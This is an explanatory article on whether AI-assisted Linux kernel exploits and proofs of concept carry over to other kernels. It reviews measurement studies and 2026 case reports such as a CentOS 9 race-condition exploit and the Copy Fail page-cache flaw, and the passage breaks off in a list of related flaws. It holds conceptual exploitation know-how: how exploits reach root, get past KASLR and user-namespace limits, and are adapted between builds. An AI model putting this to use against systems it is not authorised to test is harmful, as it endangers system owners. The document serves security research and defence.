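# Do AI-assisted exploits and bug findings hold up on systems other than the one they were shown on?

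## What it means for a bug finding or an exploit to work on another system

A *vulnerability* is a software flaw that someone could use to break a security rule. A *proof of concept* (PoC) is an input or program that triggers the flaw, usually by causing a crash, without gaining anything from it. An *exploit* is a program that uses the flaw to gain something forbidden, such as the rights of the administrator, called root on Linux. The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and limits what every other program may do. Kernel flaws therefore matter more than most, since whoever exploits one can take control of the whole machine.

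Security researchers use AI models for everything from finding flaws to finishing exploits, and many of their results come from a single target. STAR Labs' *When AI Makes 0-Days Feel Like N-Days* (2026), for instance, reports that an exploit by a researcher who had worked with AI succeeded in all ten runs on one laptop with the CentOS 9 version of Linux, but that it needs retuning for other kernels. How far that result applies to other systems depends on how Linux kernels differ from one another.

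### How one kernel becomes many

The *upstream kernel* is the main Linux source tree, where development happens. According to *Active kernel releases*, the Linux project's own overview, Linus Torvalds maintains this tree and a new version appears every nine or ten weeks. Each version usually receives fixes only until the next one comes out. The developers choose a few as longterm versions and keep fixing them for years. The overview lists six of these, released between December 2020 and November 2025.

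Linux users who have not compiled a kernel from that source themselves run a *distribution kernel*, the modified version that Ubuntu, Red Hat, Debian and others ship. Thomas-Krenn's *Linux longterm kernel versions* lists version 5.15, from 2021, as the base of Ubuntu 22.04 and version 6.12, from 2024, as the base of Debian 13, so two well-maintained systems may be based on code released three years apart. *SyzBridge*, a 2024 study by Zou, Hao and colleagues of how upstream flaws carry over to distributions, explains that each distributor also supports drivers from outside the main tree, picks further fixes from upstream and turns features on or off.

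Fixes reach the older trees through backporting, which means taking a fix from the newest version of a program and applying it to an older one. Red Hat's *Backporting Security Fixes* gives an example from outside the kernel. The developers of the PHP programming language stopped supporting version 5.3 in August 2014, and a serious flaw came to light that October. Red Hat put the fix into its own copy of 5.3 but kept the old version number. A scanner that checked only the version number would have reported a flaw that was no longer there. In the kernel, the same fix may have to be backported several times. *SoK* (Bai, She and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what happens to kernel bugs after their discovery, describes a three-line fix that developers had to backport to seven stable trees. Until every tree has the fix, kernels with quite different version numbers still share the flaw.

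Systems can also differ in their *configuration*, the options that decide which features go into the kernel, which of them load, and which ordinary users can use. Bai and colleagues report that there are thousands of these options. A *build* is one compiled copy of a program or kernel. Its code depends on the source version, configuration and compiler, so two builds from identical source can contain different code.

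A distributor may leave a piece of kernel code out, build it into the kernel itself, or ship it as a module, a separate file that the kernel loads when needed. Zou and colleagues count about 6,000 modules in a typical Ubuntu kernel. Most PoCs for a flaw in a module fail if the module is not loaded, which makes the system look safe. But this is weak protection, because the kernel loads some modules automatically when a program asks for the feature, even if the program isn't running as root. Zou and colleagues found that an ordinary user could trigger the loading of at least 316 of the 371 modules that the core of the Ubuntu 22.04 kernel can load this way.

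An option listed in a kernel's configuration file may still be off in the compiled kernel, because the tool that prepares the kernel for compiling silently switches off any option whose prerequisites are missing. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 88 known kernel flaws in *Inferring 1-Minimal Trigger Configurations for Assessing Linux Kernel CVE Triggerability*. When they wrote only the relevant options into the configuration file, the options stayed on in 55 cases, compared with 85 when their program also supplied the prerequisites. For 32 of the flaws they had a working PoC, and they removed options one at a time until the PoC stopped triggering the flaw, which left 1.63 options on average. They used kernels built from upstream source, so the figure may not hold for heavily modified ones, but it suggests that one or two settings can determine whether a known flaw is triggerable on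 a given machine. Public databases of flaws list the affected versions but rarely mention those settings.

### From a flaw to an exploit

*Assessing security vulnerabilities* (2024), a guide to rating kernel fixes, treats every repaired bug as a potential vulnerability, because the same bug can be harmless on one machine and give an attacker full control of another. Four conditions separate the two outcomes:

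- The flaw is in the code of that build.
- An ordinary user can reach the flawed code.
- Someone can trigger the flaw there.
- Someone can exploit it there.

A build can meet one condition and fail the next. Suppose the code for an old network protocol contains a flaw, and a researcher has written a PoC and then an exploit for it on a test machine. Four other machines run kernels with the same upstream version number.

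| Machine | Flaw in the build | Ordinary user can reach it | PoC triggers it | Exploit works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test machine | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Office computer, whose distributor has backported the fix | no | – | – | – |
| Web server, on which only root may load the protocol's module | yes | no | – | – |
| Busy file server, where other programs upset the PoC's timing | yes | yes | no | – |
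| Laptop, whose configuration gives the kernel's data another layout | yes | yes | yes | no |

The failures in this table are not equally good evidence that a system is safe. The office computer is safe from this flaw because it lacks the vulnerable code. On the file server, this PoC failed, but a different one might trigger the flaw. Zou and colleagues found such cases with PoCs that had to win a race between two operations. These PoCs won at the first attempt on a nearly idle test kernel but almost always lost on a full distribution with background programs running, so the researchers had to rewrite them to keep trying. The laptop may not be safe either, since a modified exploit may succeed.

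A PoC can also prove less than it seems to. Many kernel PoCs come from syzbot, a Google service that continuously runs automatically generated inputs on newly built kernels and records which ones cause crashes. Syzbot runs its tests as root, on kernels with many features enabled and error detectors compiled in. Its PoCs therefore show that root can trigger a flaw on such a kernel, but not whether an ordinary user can trigger it on a kernel in real use.

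*Aftershock* (Shehada and Qian, 2026) reports how many flaws remained at each stage of screening and testing on Android, whose kernel derives from Linux. Shehada and Qian started with 10,301 entries in the public catalogue of known flaws (CVEs, or "Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures") and screened out those that seemed irrelevant to Android, harmless or out of an app's reach, which left 152. An AI agent (a language model that can run tools and act on the results) then tried to trigger each of these from an ordinary app on a virtual Android device. It triggered 38 and turned 17 of those into working exploits.

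The agent could not trigger 114 of the flaws, even though a language model had read the code during screening and judged that an ordinary app could reach them. Permission restrictions stopped more than 60% of the failed attempts, and switched-off options stopped about another 20%. Reading the source was therefore a poor substitute for running the PoC. The kernel's developers similarly tell users in the Linux kernel documentation that large numbers of entries in their catalogue are not relevant to their systems, because any one system uses only a small part of the source.

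The last condition has traditionally taken the most work. According to *SoK* (Kurmus, Mambretti and colleagues, 2025), a survey of automated attacks on kernels, telling an exploitable flaw from a benign bug typically means writing the exploit by hand. An exploit also depends on far more details of the build than a PoC does, such as the distances between pieces of compiled code and the layout of data in memory. A change of version or configuration can therefore require a different strategy on each build, according to *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can turn PoCs into exploits.

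### Randomised addresses, user namespaces and sandboxes

A *mitigation* is a defence that makes flaws harder to exploit without removing them. Address randomisation places code and data at unpredictable positions in memory, so an exploit must either find those positions first or work without them. KASLR, the kernel's version, picks a new starting position at every boot.

User namespaces are a Linux feature that lets an ordinary user act as root inside a private compartment. This exposes parts of the kernel that only the real root could otherwise reach. A system that denies user namespaces to ordinary users may therefore be safe from a flaw that any user can exploit on a system that allows them.

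Android runs every ordinary app in a sandbox, which restricts the requests the app can make to the kernel and the files it can access. A description of the target should therefore include where the attack starts. In one of Shehada and Qian's failed cases, the agent had a program that gained root when launched from a developer's command line. The same attack failed when repackaged as an app, because the app's memory had a different layout.

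### Four questions behind the word "reliable"

People who call an exploit reliable may be answering any of these:

1. Does the exploit succeed again on the same build? How often it does so is its *run-to-run reliability*.
2. Does it work on another build without any edit? If so, it is *portable unchanged*.
3. Does it work on another build once a person or a model has modified it? If so, it is *portable after adaptation*.
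4. Does the model that helped do as well on other flaws and other targets?

Run-to-run reliability is the easiest meaning to measure and the most common. It matters because a failed kernel exploit often crashes the machine, which deprives the attacker of a second try and may alert the owner. Ten successes in ten runs are good but not conclusive evidence of reliability, because an exploit that works three times in four would still succeed ten times in a row about one time in eighteen. More runs on the same laptop would make the estimate more precise but would not show whether the exploit works on a different kernel.

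To find out whether an exploit is portable unchanged, a tester runs it as is on another build. The test is fair only on a *held-out target*, a build the developers had no access to while developing the exploit. Otherwise they may have fitted the exploit to that build, perhaps unintentionally, and a success would show only that they could make it work on two builds.

How hard it is to adapt an exploit depends partly on who adapts it and what help they have. Shehada and Qian gave their agent the source code of each new kernel and a virtual device where it could experiment as root. With that help, the agent adapted each of its 17 exploits to two more kernels, and all 34 adapted exploits passed an independent test. An attacker who had only a locked phone would face a harder task. Adapting an exploit to a second build also doesn't guarantee that it will work on a third.

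In the same experiments, success by one measure was a poor guide to success by another. On their original targets, the 17 exploits worked in a median of 90% of ten fresh starts. One worked only once in ten, yet the agent adapted it to both of its new kernels. Taken as a measure of the model's general skill, the 34 passes overstate it, because every attempt began from an exploit the agent had already completed. Across flaws, the agent succeeded on 17 out of 38, or 17 out of 152 if the count starts before the PoC. Both figures depend on the resources the experiment allowed. In 14 of the 38 cases, the agent used up its $1,250 budget before gaining root, so a larger budget might have produced more exploits.

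Kurmus and colleagues consider the lack of reproducibility across kernel versions an open problem in their field because it makes results hard to compare across papers. Success rates are also hard to compare when they are reported without the specific build, starting point and budget.

### What "AI-assisted" can mean

The label covers very different divisions of labour between a person and a model:

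- The model found the flaw, and a person did the rest.
- The model wrote the PoC.
- The model tuned an exploit, for instance by making it faster or less likely to crash.
- The model wrote the exploit, starting from a flaw and a PoC that it had received.
- The model did everything.

Several of these can apply at once. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched* reports that in the CentOS case AI found the flaw, produced the PoC and helped trigger the flaw more reliably, but the researcher stresses that his own judgement remained crucial, especially in the fine-tuning. The ten successful runs are therefore the combined result of the researcher's work and the AI's. In ExploitGym, by contrast, the agent receives the PoC and a description of the flaw, so the score reflects its ability to write exploits, not to find bugs.

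Shehada and Qian's agent came closest to doing every step itself. It wrote the PoC, the exploit and the adaptations with no human guidance on technique, but it did not find the flaws. It worked on n-days, which are flaws that are already public, and each task began with the upstream fix, which shows where the mistake was. An agent looking for 0-days, flaws that the software's maintainers do not yet know about, has no fix to start from.

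## Measurement studies of exploits and bug reports moved between kernels

Kernel exploits written without AI were also mostly developed for one target at a time, so their record on other kernels is a fairer baseline for AI-assisted exploits than an ideal exploit that works everywhere. Two teams have measured how well exploits and bug reports carry over to other kernels. In *AEM* (2023), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues ran published exploits on other kernel versions. Zou and colleagues ran syzbot's proof-of-concept programs on Ubuntu, Fedora, Debian and SUSE.

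### Published exploits on other versions

Jiang and colleagues collected 78 public exploits for kernel flaws from 2016 to 2021. They read the code comments and accompanying articles to see which versions each author claimed to support. About 80% of the exploits targeted a single version, counting those with no stated target as single-version. Because the figure is based on the authors' claims, some of these exploits may also work on other versions.

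To find out how often that happens, the researchers spent at least 24 hours on each case and reproduced 28 exploits, for 22 flaws, in the environments that the exploits' authors had suggested. They then paired each exploit with 13 kernels, making 364 pairs: nine upstream versions between 4.1 and 4.16, two Ubuntu kernels and two Android kernels. They removed 154 pairs by hand because the kernel either lacked the flawed code or already had the fix. Of the remaining 210 pairs, 28 matched an exploit with its own version, and 182 tested it on a different kernel.

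The exploits triggered their flaws in all 210 pairs. In the 182 tests on a different kernel, they worked unchanged in 92 and failed in 90. All 90 failures therefore happened on kernels where the exploit had already triggered its flaw.

Jiang and colleagues counted an exploit as working if it gained the same intermediate power over the kernel as on the version it was written for, such as the power to redirect what the kernel executes next. They did not check whether it went on to gain root. A complete exploit has further steps, including getting past defences, and can fail at those. The number of complete exploits that were portable without changes may therefore be lower than 92.

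The overall success rate of about 50% is also a poor predictor for any particular exploit, because results differed widely between exploits. Thirteen of the 28 never failed on another affected kernel, although for one of them the set contained no other affected kernel. The other 15 failed in 90 of their 120 tests.

Even two exploits for the same flaw could differ in how well they worked on other kernels. One exploit for a flaw from 2017 worked unchanged on all 11 other kernels that had the flaw, including the Ubuntu and Android ones. A second exploit relied on a link between two pieces of kernel data that later versions lack, and its strategy was impossible on four of the kernels. Someone who tested only the second exploit might have concluded that those four kernels were safe.

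### Why exploits break between builds

Jiang and colleagues trace most of the failures to two kinds of change. The first is in the kernel's code. One exploit, written for version 4.1, overwrote memory that included a lock, a marker that stops two tasks from using the same data at once. Version 4.1 reset the lock without checking it, but version 4.4 checks it first. Because the exploit had filled the lock with junk, the newer kernel waited forever for it to be released.

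The other kind is a change in data layout. The kernel groups related values in structures, and developers often add, remove or reorder those values. An exploit that overwrites one value needs the value's exact distance from the start of its structure. In the same example, that distance had changed by a few bytes in version 4.4, so the exploit would have missed its target even without the lock.

The researchers built a program, also called AEM (for "automated exploit migration"), to repair exploits that had broken in these ways. It compares an exploit's behaviour on the kernel where it works with its behaviour on the new one, and adjusts the exploit until the two match. It succeeded in 56 of the 90 failed cases. Of those 56, 53 involved changes in data layout and 10 involved changes in code, including seven that involved both.

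| Outcome on a different kernel that has the flaw | Tests |
|---|---|
| Exploit worked unchanged | 92 |
| Exploit worked after automatic adaptation | 56 |
| The program could not run the exploit | 11 |
| The exploit's strategy was impossible on that kernel | 23 |
| Total | 182 |

Jiang and colleagues report a success rate of 83.5%, which excludes the 23 cases where the strategy was impossible. Across all 90 failures, the rate is 62%. They also state that 67 of the 90 kernels were exploitable in the same way as the original, but only 56 of these were demonstrated. The other 11 are plausible, but the program could not run them because its underlying software could not simulate a machine with several processors.

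The 23 remaining cases show what adjusting an exploit cannot fix:

- In ten, the new kernel kept two kinds of data in separate memory pools, while the exploit needed them in the same pool.
- In six, the kernel's settings ruled the strategy out, for instance by making the data that the exploit overwrote read-only.
- In five, a data structure no longer had the part that the exploit used.
- In two, the kernel lacked a feature on which the exploit depended.

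These kernels were not necessarily safe. In the ten cases with separate pools, the flaw might have been exploitable again with different data, but finding that data would have meant devising part of the exploit again.

Moving an exploit to a newer kernel also seems harder than moving it to an older one. In a count of the individual results, the strategy was impossible in 11 of the 39 tests on an upstream version newer than the exploit's own, and in 8 of the 88 tests on an older one. A few exploits account for most of these cases, so the difference may be partly chance. But the difference fits the reasons in the list, since kernel developers add defences and remove old structures over time. Most of the upstream tests were on older versions, where the strategy was less often impossible.

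When an exploit's strategy still worked on the other kernel, the repair was usually small, averaging 1.36 adjustments per exploit. A migration took about 11 hours on average, ranging from under an hour to almost four days, and the program spent most of that time recording what the kernel did. Jiang and colleagues believe this is at least as fast as a human analyst, but they did not time any analysts.

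### Upstream PoCs on four distributions

Zou and colleagues started one step earlier, by asking whether a PoC still triggers its flaw. They chose 230 memory errors that syzbot had reported between 2020 and 2022, almost all of them in the upstream kernel. They paired each error with the distribution releases that were supported when syzbot found it and had not yet received a fix. This produced 8,032 pairs across 43 releases from four vendors. According to *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), a study of AI agents that reproduce known kernel flaws, fixes often take dozens of days to reach distributions, and some take more than half a year.

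The researchers ran each PoC as root in a virtual machine for up to ten minutes. If it triggered the flaw, they ran it again as an ordinary user. They kept each distributor's kernel configuration but switched on an error detector and a few other test options, so the kernels were close but not identical to the ones that users run.

On average across the four vendors, the PoCs triggered 19.1% of the flaws when run as root and 0.9% when run as an ordinary user. The researchers then applied SyzBridge, their program for adapting PoCs to a distribution. The table shows how many of the 230 flaws the PoCs triggered before and after adaptation.

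| Distribution | Root, original PoC | Root, adapted PoC | Ordinary user, original PoC | Ordinary user, adapted PoC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | 55 | 86 | 2 | 27 |
| Fedora | 58 | 77 | 3 | 46 |
| Debian | 33 | 63 | 2 | 21 |
| SUSE | 29 | 57 | 1 | 18 |

Adaptation raised the average share of flaws that could be triggered to about 31% as root and 12% as an ordinary user. Zou and colleagues correctly describe the increase for ordinary users as 1,300%, but it started from an average of only two flaws per vendor.

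A flaw counts for a vendor in these percentages if the PoC triggered it on any of that vendor's releases, even if only one, so the percentages are not the odds for a single machine. The results also vary widely by vendor. With adapted PoCs, an ordinary user could trigger 46 flaws on Fedora but only 18 on SUSE.

### Missing code and a different environment

To learn why PoCs failed, Zou and colleagues examined 50 of the flaws by hand on one release from each vendor, which made 200 pairs. They drew the sample from flaws whose PoCs had failed or had needed root, so it contains more failures than the full set would. As root, the PoCs triggered the flaw in 18 pairs and failed in 182:

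| Reason for failure as root | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The change that introduced the flaw had never reached the distribution's kernel | 120 |
| Other code that the flaw needs was missing from the compiled kernel | 41 |
| Something in the environment got in the way | 20 |
| The distribution's code differed slightly | 1 |

Of the 182 failures, 161 occurred because the kernel lacked code that the flaw needs. Those systems were safe from the flaw, and no adaptation of the PoC could have helped. The environment mattered more than the code only among the other 21 failures, which a better PoC could overcome. This surprised the researchers, who had expected differences in code to be the main cause.

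The environment includes everything around the flawed code, such as which modules are loaded, which devices are free and which other programs are running. Background programs contributed to 13 of the 20 environmental failures, missing modules to 10, and a missing device that exists only on test kernels to 3. Some pairs had more than one of these problems.

A PoC can fail for reasons unrelated to the flaw it exploits. Some PoCs, for example, mount a prepared disk image, which requires a loop device, a kernel feature that treats a file as a disk. Ubuntu comes with several apps in a format called snap, which occupy most of the loop devices as soon as the machine starts, and a PoC that finds no free device fails. Debian's kernel ships loop device support as a module, so a PoC may fail there because the module has not loaded. The loop module accounted for 17 of the 21 Debian flaws that needed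 a module.

An ordinary user must also get past the kernel's permission checks. SyzBridge removed the need for root in 104 cases, counting each flaw once per vendor, and relied on user namespaces in 103 of them. Nearly all of these cases would therefore need root again on a system that denies user namespaces to ordinary users. That setting could change the result of a portability test more than moving to another kernel version.

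Zou and colleagues rechecked 40 pairs in which even the adapted PoC had failed, and found that the flaw was absent in 36. In two of the other four, the PoC had failed only because of the time limit. It had to win a race, and did so when given more time, once within an hour and once after 23 hours. In the remaining two, the PoC failed because the program had not recorded enough of its behaviour to adapt it.

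### Why triggering carried over in one study and rarely in the other

Jiang and colleagues triggered the flaw in every test, while Zou and colleagues triggered it in less than a fifth of cases, even as root. The two teams selected their material very differently, which may explain the gap.

Jiang and colleagues used published exploits and kept only those they could reproduce. The exploit writers had normally chosen flaws that seemed worth the effort and made the triggers work well enough to build on. Zou and colleagues used bugs found by syzbot, which nobody had selected for their importance to real systems. Many features of syzbot's test kernels were also missing from the distributions.

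The teams also treated unaffected kernels differently. Jiang and colleagues excluded every kernel that lacked the flawed code. Zou and colleagues excluded kernels that had received the fix but kept those that had never contained the flaw. Excluding those too raises the share of PoCs that worked as root in their hand-checked sample from 18 in 200 (9%) to 18 in 80 (about 23%), which narrows the gap between the two studies' results but does not close it.

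The two studies also used different kernels. Most of Jiang and colleagues' tests used plain upstream versions, while Zou and colleagues ran complete distributions with all their background programs. This difference probably explains some failures, especially those of PoCs that had to win a race, but it is unlikely to be the main reason, since the published exploits also triggered their flaws in all 55 tests on an Ubuntu or Android kernel other than their own.

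The two sets of results therefore describe different stages. Zou and colleagues show that a raw crash report from a test kernel often does not apply to a given distribution. Jiang and colleagues show that even when a flaw is known to be present and triggerable, the exploit still fails about half the time, mostly because of data layout. Multiplying the two rates would not give a valid estimate of how many crash reports lead to portable exploits, because the flaws in the two studies come from such different populations.

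Claims about the severity of upstream bugs have the same problem. SyzScope, an earlier program, analysed bugs on the upstream kernel and classified 183 of them as high-risk. The original PoCs triggered only 39 of these on any of the four distributions, and only two when run as an ordinary user.

### Defences differ between distributions

Jiang and colleagues stopped at the intermediate step, so they left out most of the defences that a complete exploit must get past. *Take a Deep Step into Linux Kernel Hardening Effectiveness* (2026) examines how much those defences vary. In it, Hu, Ding and colleagues studied 51 kernel defences and 121 public exploits. They installed ten popular distributions in June 2025 and recorded which defences were on by default.

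The number ranged from 17 in MX Linux AHS, a variant for recent hardware, to 38 in a security-focused version of Arch Linux. Debian had 27, Ubuntu 28, Fedora 32 and Red Hat Enterprise Linux 33. The MX variant left KASLR off, although the upstream kernel turns it on by default. An exploit developed on that system would not have to work out where the kernel lies in memory. On Ubuntu the same exploit would probably need an extra step, and perhaps a second flaw that reveals the kernel's position.

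Some of these defences change details that exploits depend on. Five of the ten distributions enabled a defence that spreads the kernel's data over several memory pools, in a pattern that changes at every boot. This can separate data that an exploit needs to have together, and ten of Jiang and colleagues' migrations failed because of such separation. Because the pattern changes, the defence can also make an exploit less reliable from run to run on a single machine. Another defence shuffles the order of values within structures when the kernel is compiled, which could give each build a different layout. Most distributions leave it off, partly because they must publish the shuffle's secret seed so that outside developers can compile modules.

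An exploit's portability can also change over time within one distribution. Between June 2023 and June 2025, Fedora went from 25 of these defences to 32, and Gentoo from 24 to 32. Success on an older release is therefore weaker evidence that an exploit will work on the current one than readers might assume from the shared name.

However, Hu and colleagues consider 31 of the 51 defences obsolete or possible to bypass, so a distribution with more of them is not necessarily harder to exploit. They compared the settings of the ten distributions without running the 121 exploits on them, so their survey shows that the distributions differ but not how many exploits would fail as a result.

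### Single targets in human research

Even researchers who study portability often demonstrate their own exploits on one system. Zou and colleagues used adapted PoCs to identify 53 high-risk bugs that an ordinary user could probably exploit on at least one distribution. They picked five with no publicly known exploit and gained root with all five, each on one affected distribution. One exploit got past all the defences of the latest Ubuntu kernel. For the other four, the researchers first switched off KASLR and other defences. These tests confirmed that the bugs were exploitable, which was their purpose, but did not establish how many systems the exploits would work on.

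Programs that generate exploits have the same weakness. In their survey of automated kernel attacks, Kurmus and colleagues explain that most of these programs rely on templates or on knowledge specific to certain kernels, and depend on other software that changes between versions. This makes them hard to compare. Jiang and colleagues tried to compare AEM with two earlier programs, FUZE and KOOBE. FUZE would not run because its public release lacked two essential parts, and KOOBE produced no working exploit for any of the three cases within its scope.

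Kurmus and colleagues propose that researchers agree on one kernel version and use it for several years, much as biologists use the worm *C. elegans* as a standard organism. This would make comparisons fairer, though they accept that the version would become outdated. But it would not help with portability, because a program fitted to that kernel would look as good as one that worked more widely. Researchers would still need to test on other builds.

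The survey also criticises how researchers choose their bugs. Each team chooses its own, which is likely to favour its method, and few teams measure the limits they mention in their papers. The survey suggests using a shared set of bugs or choosing them at random. The same criticism applies to case reports about AI, where a single success is weak evidence unless it is clear how many flaws and targets the researcher tried.

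Single-target results were thus normal for human work, so it would be unfair to count them against AI alone. Language models produced none of the exploits or PoCs that Jiang, Zou and their colleagues tested, so the studies cannot show whether AI-assisted exploits carry over better or worse. A model that can run hundreds of trials on one test machine may fit its exploit to that machine more closely than a person would. But a model may also make it possible to support ten versions with little effort, which human exploit writers seldom did. The small repairs that sufficed in AEM suggest that many exploit writers stopped at one version because they had no reason to continue, rather than because the next one was difficult.

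In both studies, conventional programs made the changes by following rules that the researchers had written for known kinds of failure, so the results don't measure a model's ability to adapt an exploit. Neither program could invent a new strategy when the old one was impossible, as in 23 of Jiang and colleagues' cases. Testing whether a model can do so requires experiments like those of Shehada and Qian, in which an AI agent did the adapting. The failure rates may also be different on the kernels that AI-assisted researchers attack today, because all the kernels in AEM predate version 5.15 from 2021 and the newest flaws in SyzBridge date from 2022.

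## Case reports of AI-assisted exploits

Case reports from 2026 describe exploits that a model helped to write for kernels in use today, which Jiang, Zou and their colleagues could not cover. Each report describes a single success. Its writer has usually also chosen the target, decided when the exploit was finished and selected what to publish, so the details of a case matter more than its headline.

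### An exploit fitted to CentOS 9

An intern at STAR Labs, a security company in Singapore, developed the CentOS 9 exploit during an internship that was his first look into the Linux kernel. It attacks a race condition in the code that schedules network packets. One task frees a piece of memory that another is about to use, and the attacker has to put his own data there between the two steps. AI found the flaw, wrote the proof of concept, and helped the intern cut the time needed to win the race from over 15 minutes to about five seconds. He describes the rest of the exploit as his own work.

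The exploit can start only on a system whose kernel includes two optional features of the packet scheduler, either built in or as modules. The system must also let ordinary users create user namespaces, because the attacker needs permission to change network settings and can get it only inside one.

The final stage of the exploit depends much more closely on the build. The intern's first version used a general technique that he had to tune for each machine, because it depended on which other modules the kernel had loaded. It also sometimes failed for reasons he could not explain. On the CentOS kernel he found a simpler method, which made the exploit more reliable on the contest system. When the exploit takes control, the compiled code happens to hold the address of the attacker's data in one of the registers, the few storage slots that the processor works with directly. The method works only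 on kernels compiled to use that register in the same way, and it fails on later ones. The exploit also contains fixed distances to pieces of kernel code, so it has to be retuned for other builds.

The intern says a similar shortcut will be much harder to find on some kernels and impossible on others. If he started again, he would try to change only the kernel's data, so that the exploit wouldn't rely on fixed distances to the kernel's code.

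All ten of his runs succeeded, six in 9 to 11 seconds and four in 47 to 111. He suspects that heat had slowed the laptop's processor, and he let it cool after the seventh run, so conditions differed between runs. The exploit checked only occasionally whether it had succeeded, so some of the fast runs had probably finished sooner than their times suggest. Even the slowest run was fast enough for TyphoonPwn, the hacking contest the exploit was meant for, which allowed three attempts within 30 minutes.

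The contest would have been the first test of the exploit by outsiders, on a laptop with a slightly different Intel processor. The organisers drew a random order for the 11 participants and stopped once three had gained root. That happened before the intern's turn, which was eighth, so nobody ran his exploit. Another researcher had reported the same flaw two days before the contest, which supports the claim that the flaw is real but isn't evidence that the exploit works.

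About two months later, the intern recorded a demonstration. The image he had first installed, from 26 May 2026, was no longer available for download, so he installed one from 6 July in a virtual machine. He updated the exploit's build-specific values before running it. The demonstration therefore shows, in one recorded run by the exploit's author, that the exploit can be adapted to a slightly newer build of the same distribution. It does not test whether the unmodified exploit would work on a build made after it was written.

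The evidence of portability is stronger for a later exploit by the same intern. He found two more flaws, both in the kernel's performance-monitoring code. One gives the attacker an overwrite that is difficult to control, and he describes no exploit for it. He quickly turned the other into an exploit that he calls reliable, and he reports that it also worked on Arch Linux with kernel 7.0.12. He does not say how often he ran it or whether he had to change any values for Arch.

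These two flaws, however, affect fewer kinds of system. An ordinary user can reach them only on a physical machine with an Intel processor, and only if the system's settings allow enough access to performance monitoring. Arch and Red Hat-based distributions allow it, but Debian-based ones do not. Almost all cloud servers are virtual machines without access to the necessary hardware feature, so the flaws are reachable mainly on desktop computers. An exploit can thus carry over well between systems where its flaw is reachable, even if there are few of them.

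### Copy Fail and the claim of "every distribution"

The opposite case became public on 29 April 2026, when the security company Theori disclosed a flaw in the Linux kernel's cryptography code. Im (2026) wrote in the announcement, *Copy Fail*, that a 732-byte Python script could use the flaw to gain root on "essentially all Linux distributions shipped since 2017". The flaw lets an ordinary user change four bytes at a time in the page cache, where the kernel keeps copies of files in memory. The script changes the cached copy of a program that always runs with root's rights, then starts that program.

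Theori tested the script on four distributions and gained root on each. The flaw's project page, Xint Code's *Copy Fail*, lists the same four and says that other distributions with affected kernels, including Debian, Arch, Fedora and Rocky, "behave the same". That second claim is a prediction covering kernels back to 2017, whereas the four tested kernels are versions 6.12, 6.17 and 6.18, the oldest of which dates from 2024.

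Within a day, a researcher known as Solar Designer independently tested the script and found that it failed on a default installation of Rocky Linux 9.7, according to a message quoted in *CVE-2026-31431* (Medina-Heigl Hernandez, 2026) on a public security mailing list. The kernel was vulnerable, but the script needs a function added in Python 3.10, and Rocky installs version 3.9. The script worked with Python 3.11. Medina-Heigl Hernandez replied that the Python requirement would hardly slow attackers down, because others had already rewritten the script as compiled programs that do not need Python.

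In an article by Bugcrowd, a company that runs programmes for reporting flaws, the writer says that he ran the script himself and that it is real, but he does not name the system. He also mentions that he once taught Theori's founders. Kodem's *CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail)* reports that CloudLinux, a distribution for web hosting, confirmed that the flaw affects four of its versions. This is evidence that the flaw exists on more systems, but not that the script works on them.

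| System | Who tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu 24.04, kernel 6.17 | Theori | Script gained root |
| Amazon Linux 2023, kernel 6.18 | Theori | Script gained root |
| Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10.1, kernel 6.12 | Theori | Script gained root |
| SUSE 16, kernel 6.12 | Theori | Script gained root |
| Rocky Linux 9.7 with its default Python 3.9 | Solar Designer | Script failed |
| Rocky Linux 9.7 with Python 3.11 | Solar Designer | Script worked |
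| A system he does not name | Bugcrowd's writer | Script worked |
| CloudLinux 7h, 8, 9 and 10 | CloudLinux, according to Kodem | Flaw confirmed, no result given for the script |

Taken literally, the claim that one script works on every distribution since 2017 is wrong. The script needs Python 3.10 or later, and Python 3.10 came out in October 2021, so no distribution released before then could run the script with its original Python version. But the exploit did work unchanged on four current distributions from four vendors, and an outsider made it work on a fifth by using a newer Python. No other exploit discussed here was shown to be nearly as portable.

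Xint Code also rates the exploit's reliability at "100%, single shot", compared with 30–80% per attempt for typical Linux exploits. It gives no source for the 30–80% range and no number of runs for the 100% figure, though that figure is plausible because the exploit does not have to win a race.

Theori presents Copy Fail as an AI-assisted finding. Taeyang Lee, a Theori researcher, had noticed that ordinary programs can pass cached files into the cryptography code and suspected that this could be a source of flaws. The company then gave Xint Code, its AI tool for auditing software, a short instruction containing Lee's observation. About an hour later, Copy Fail was the most severe result. Bugcrowd's writer emphasised that an AI system had found such a flaw in about an hour, a figure that leaves out the earlier research used to direct the tool.

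### Why logic flaws carry over better

The CentOS exploit and Copy Fail both give an ordinary user root, but they require different knowledge of the kernel. The CentOS flaw is a memory corruption bug, in which the kernel uses memory that no longer holds what it should. To exploit it, an attacker must know details of memory that differ between builds.

Copy Fail is a logic flaw. The kernel carries out operations that are each legitimate, but their combination has an effect that its developers failed to rule out. Im traces the combination to three changes, made in 2011, 2015 and 2017, each reasonable by itself. The attacker requests the operations through the interface that ordinary programs use, naming a file and a position within it, and the kernel finds the right place in memory. Since the attacker never needs an address or the layout of a data structure, the changes behind most of the failures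 that Jiang and colleagues found do not affect this exploit.

A logic flaw must still be present and reachable for an exploit to work, and Copy Fail also needs a suitable program to overwrite. These three conditions were widely met because distributions enable the cryptography interface by default and nearly all of them include the program that the script targets. Dirty Pipe, a similar flaw from 2022, affected only kernels from version 5.8 onwards, according to Xint Code. There is therefore reason to expect an exploit for a logic flaw to work wherever the flaw is present and reachable, but the number of such systems has to be established separately.

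The simplest defence was less portable than the exploit. Until a fixed kernel was available, Im advised users to stop the kernel from loading the module with the faulty code. But Rice (2026) points out in *Copy Fail and Its Descendants*, an analysis for the security company VulnCheck, that some systems have this code built into the kernel itself, so they have no module to block.

### Related flaws, copies and a wrong label

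Rice describes four related flaws that researchers disclosed in the weeks after Copy Fail, many of them with the help of AI. All four let an attacker change the page cache, but they differ greatly in where they work:

- Dirty Frag is the name for two flaws in the network code. The first public exploit for one of them also needed a way around AppArmor, a security system that restricted user namespaces. The other requires a search for a suitable encryption key, which takes a lot of computing power if the attacker wants to change more than a few bytes.
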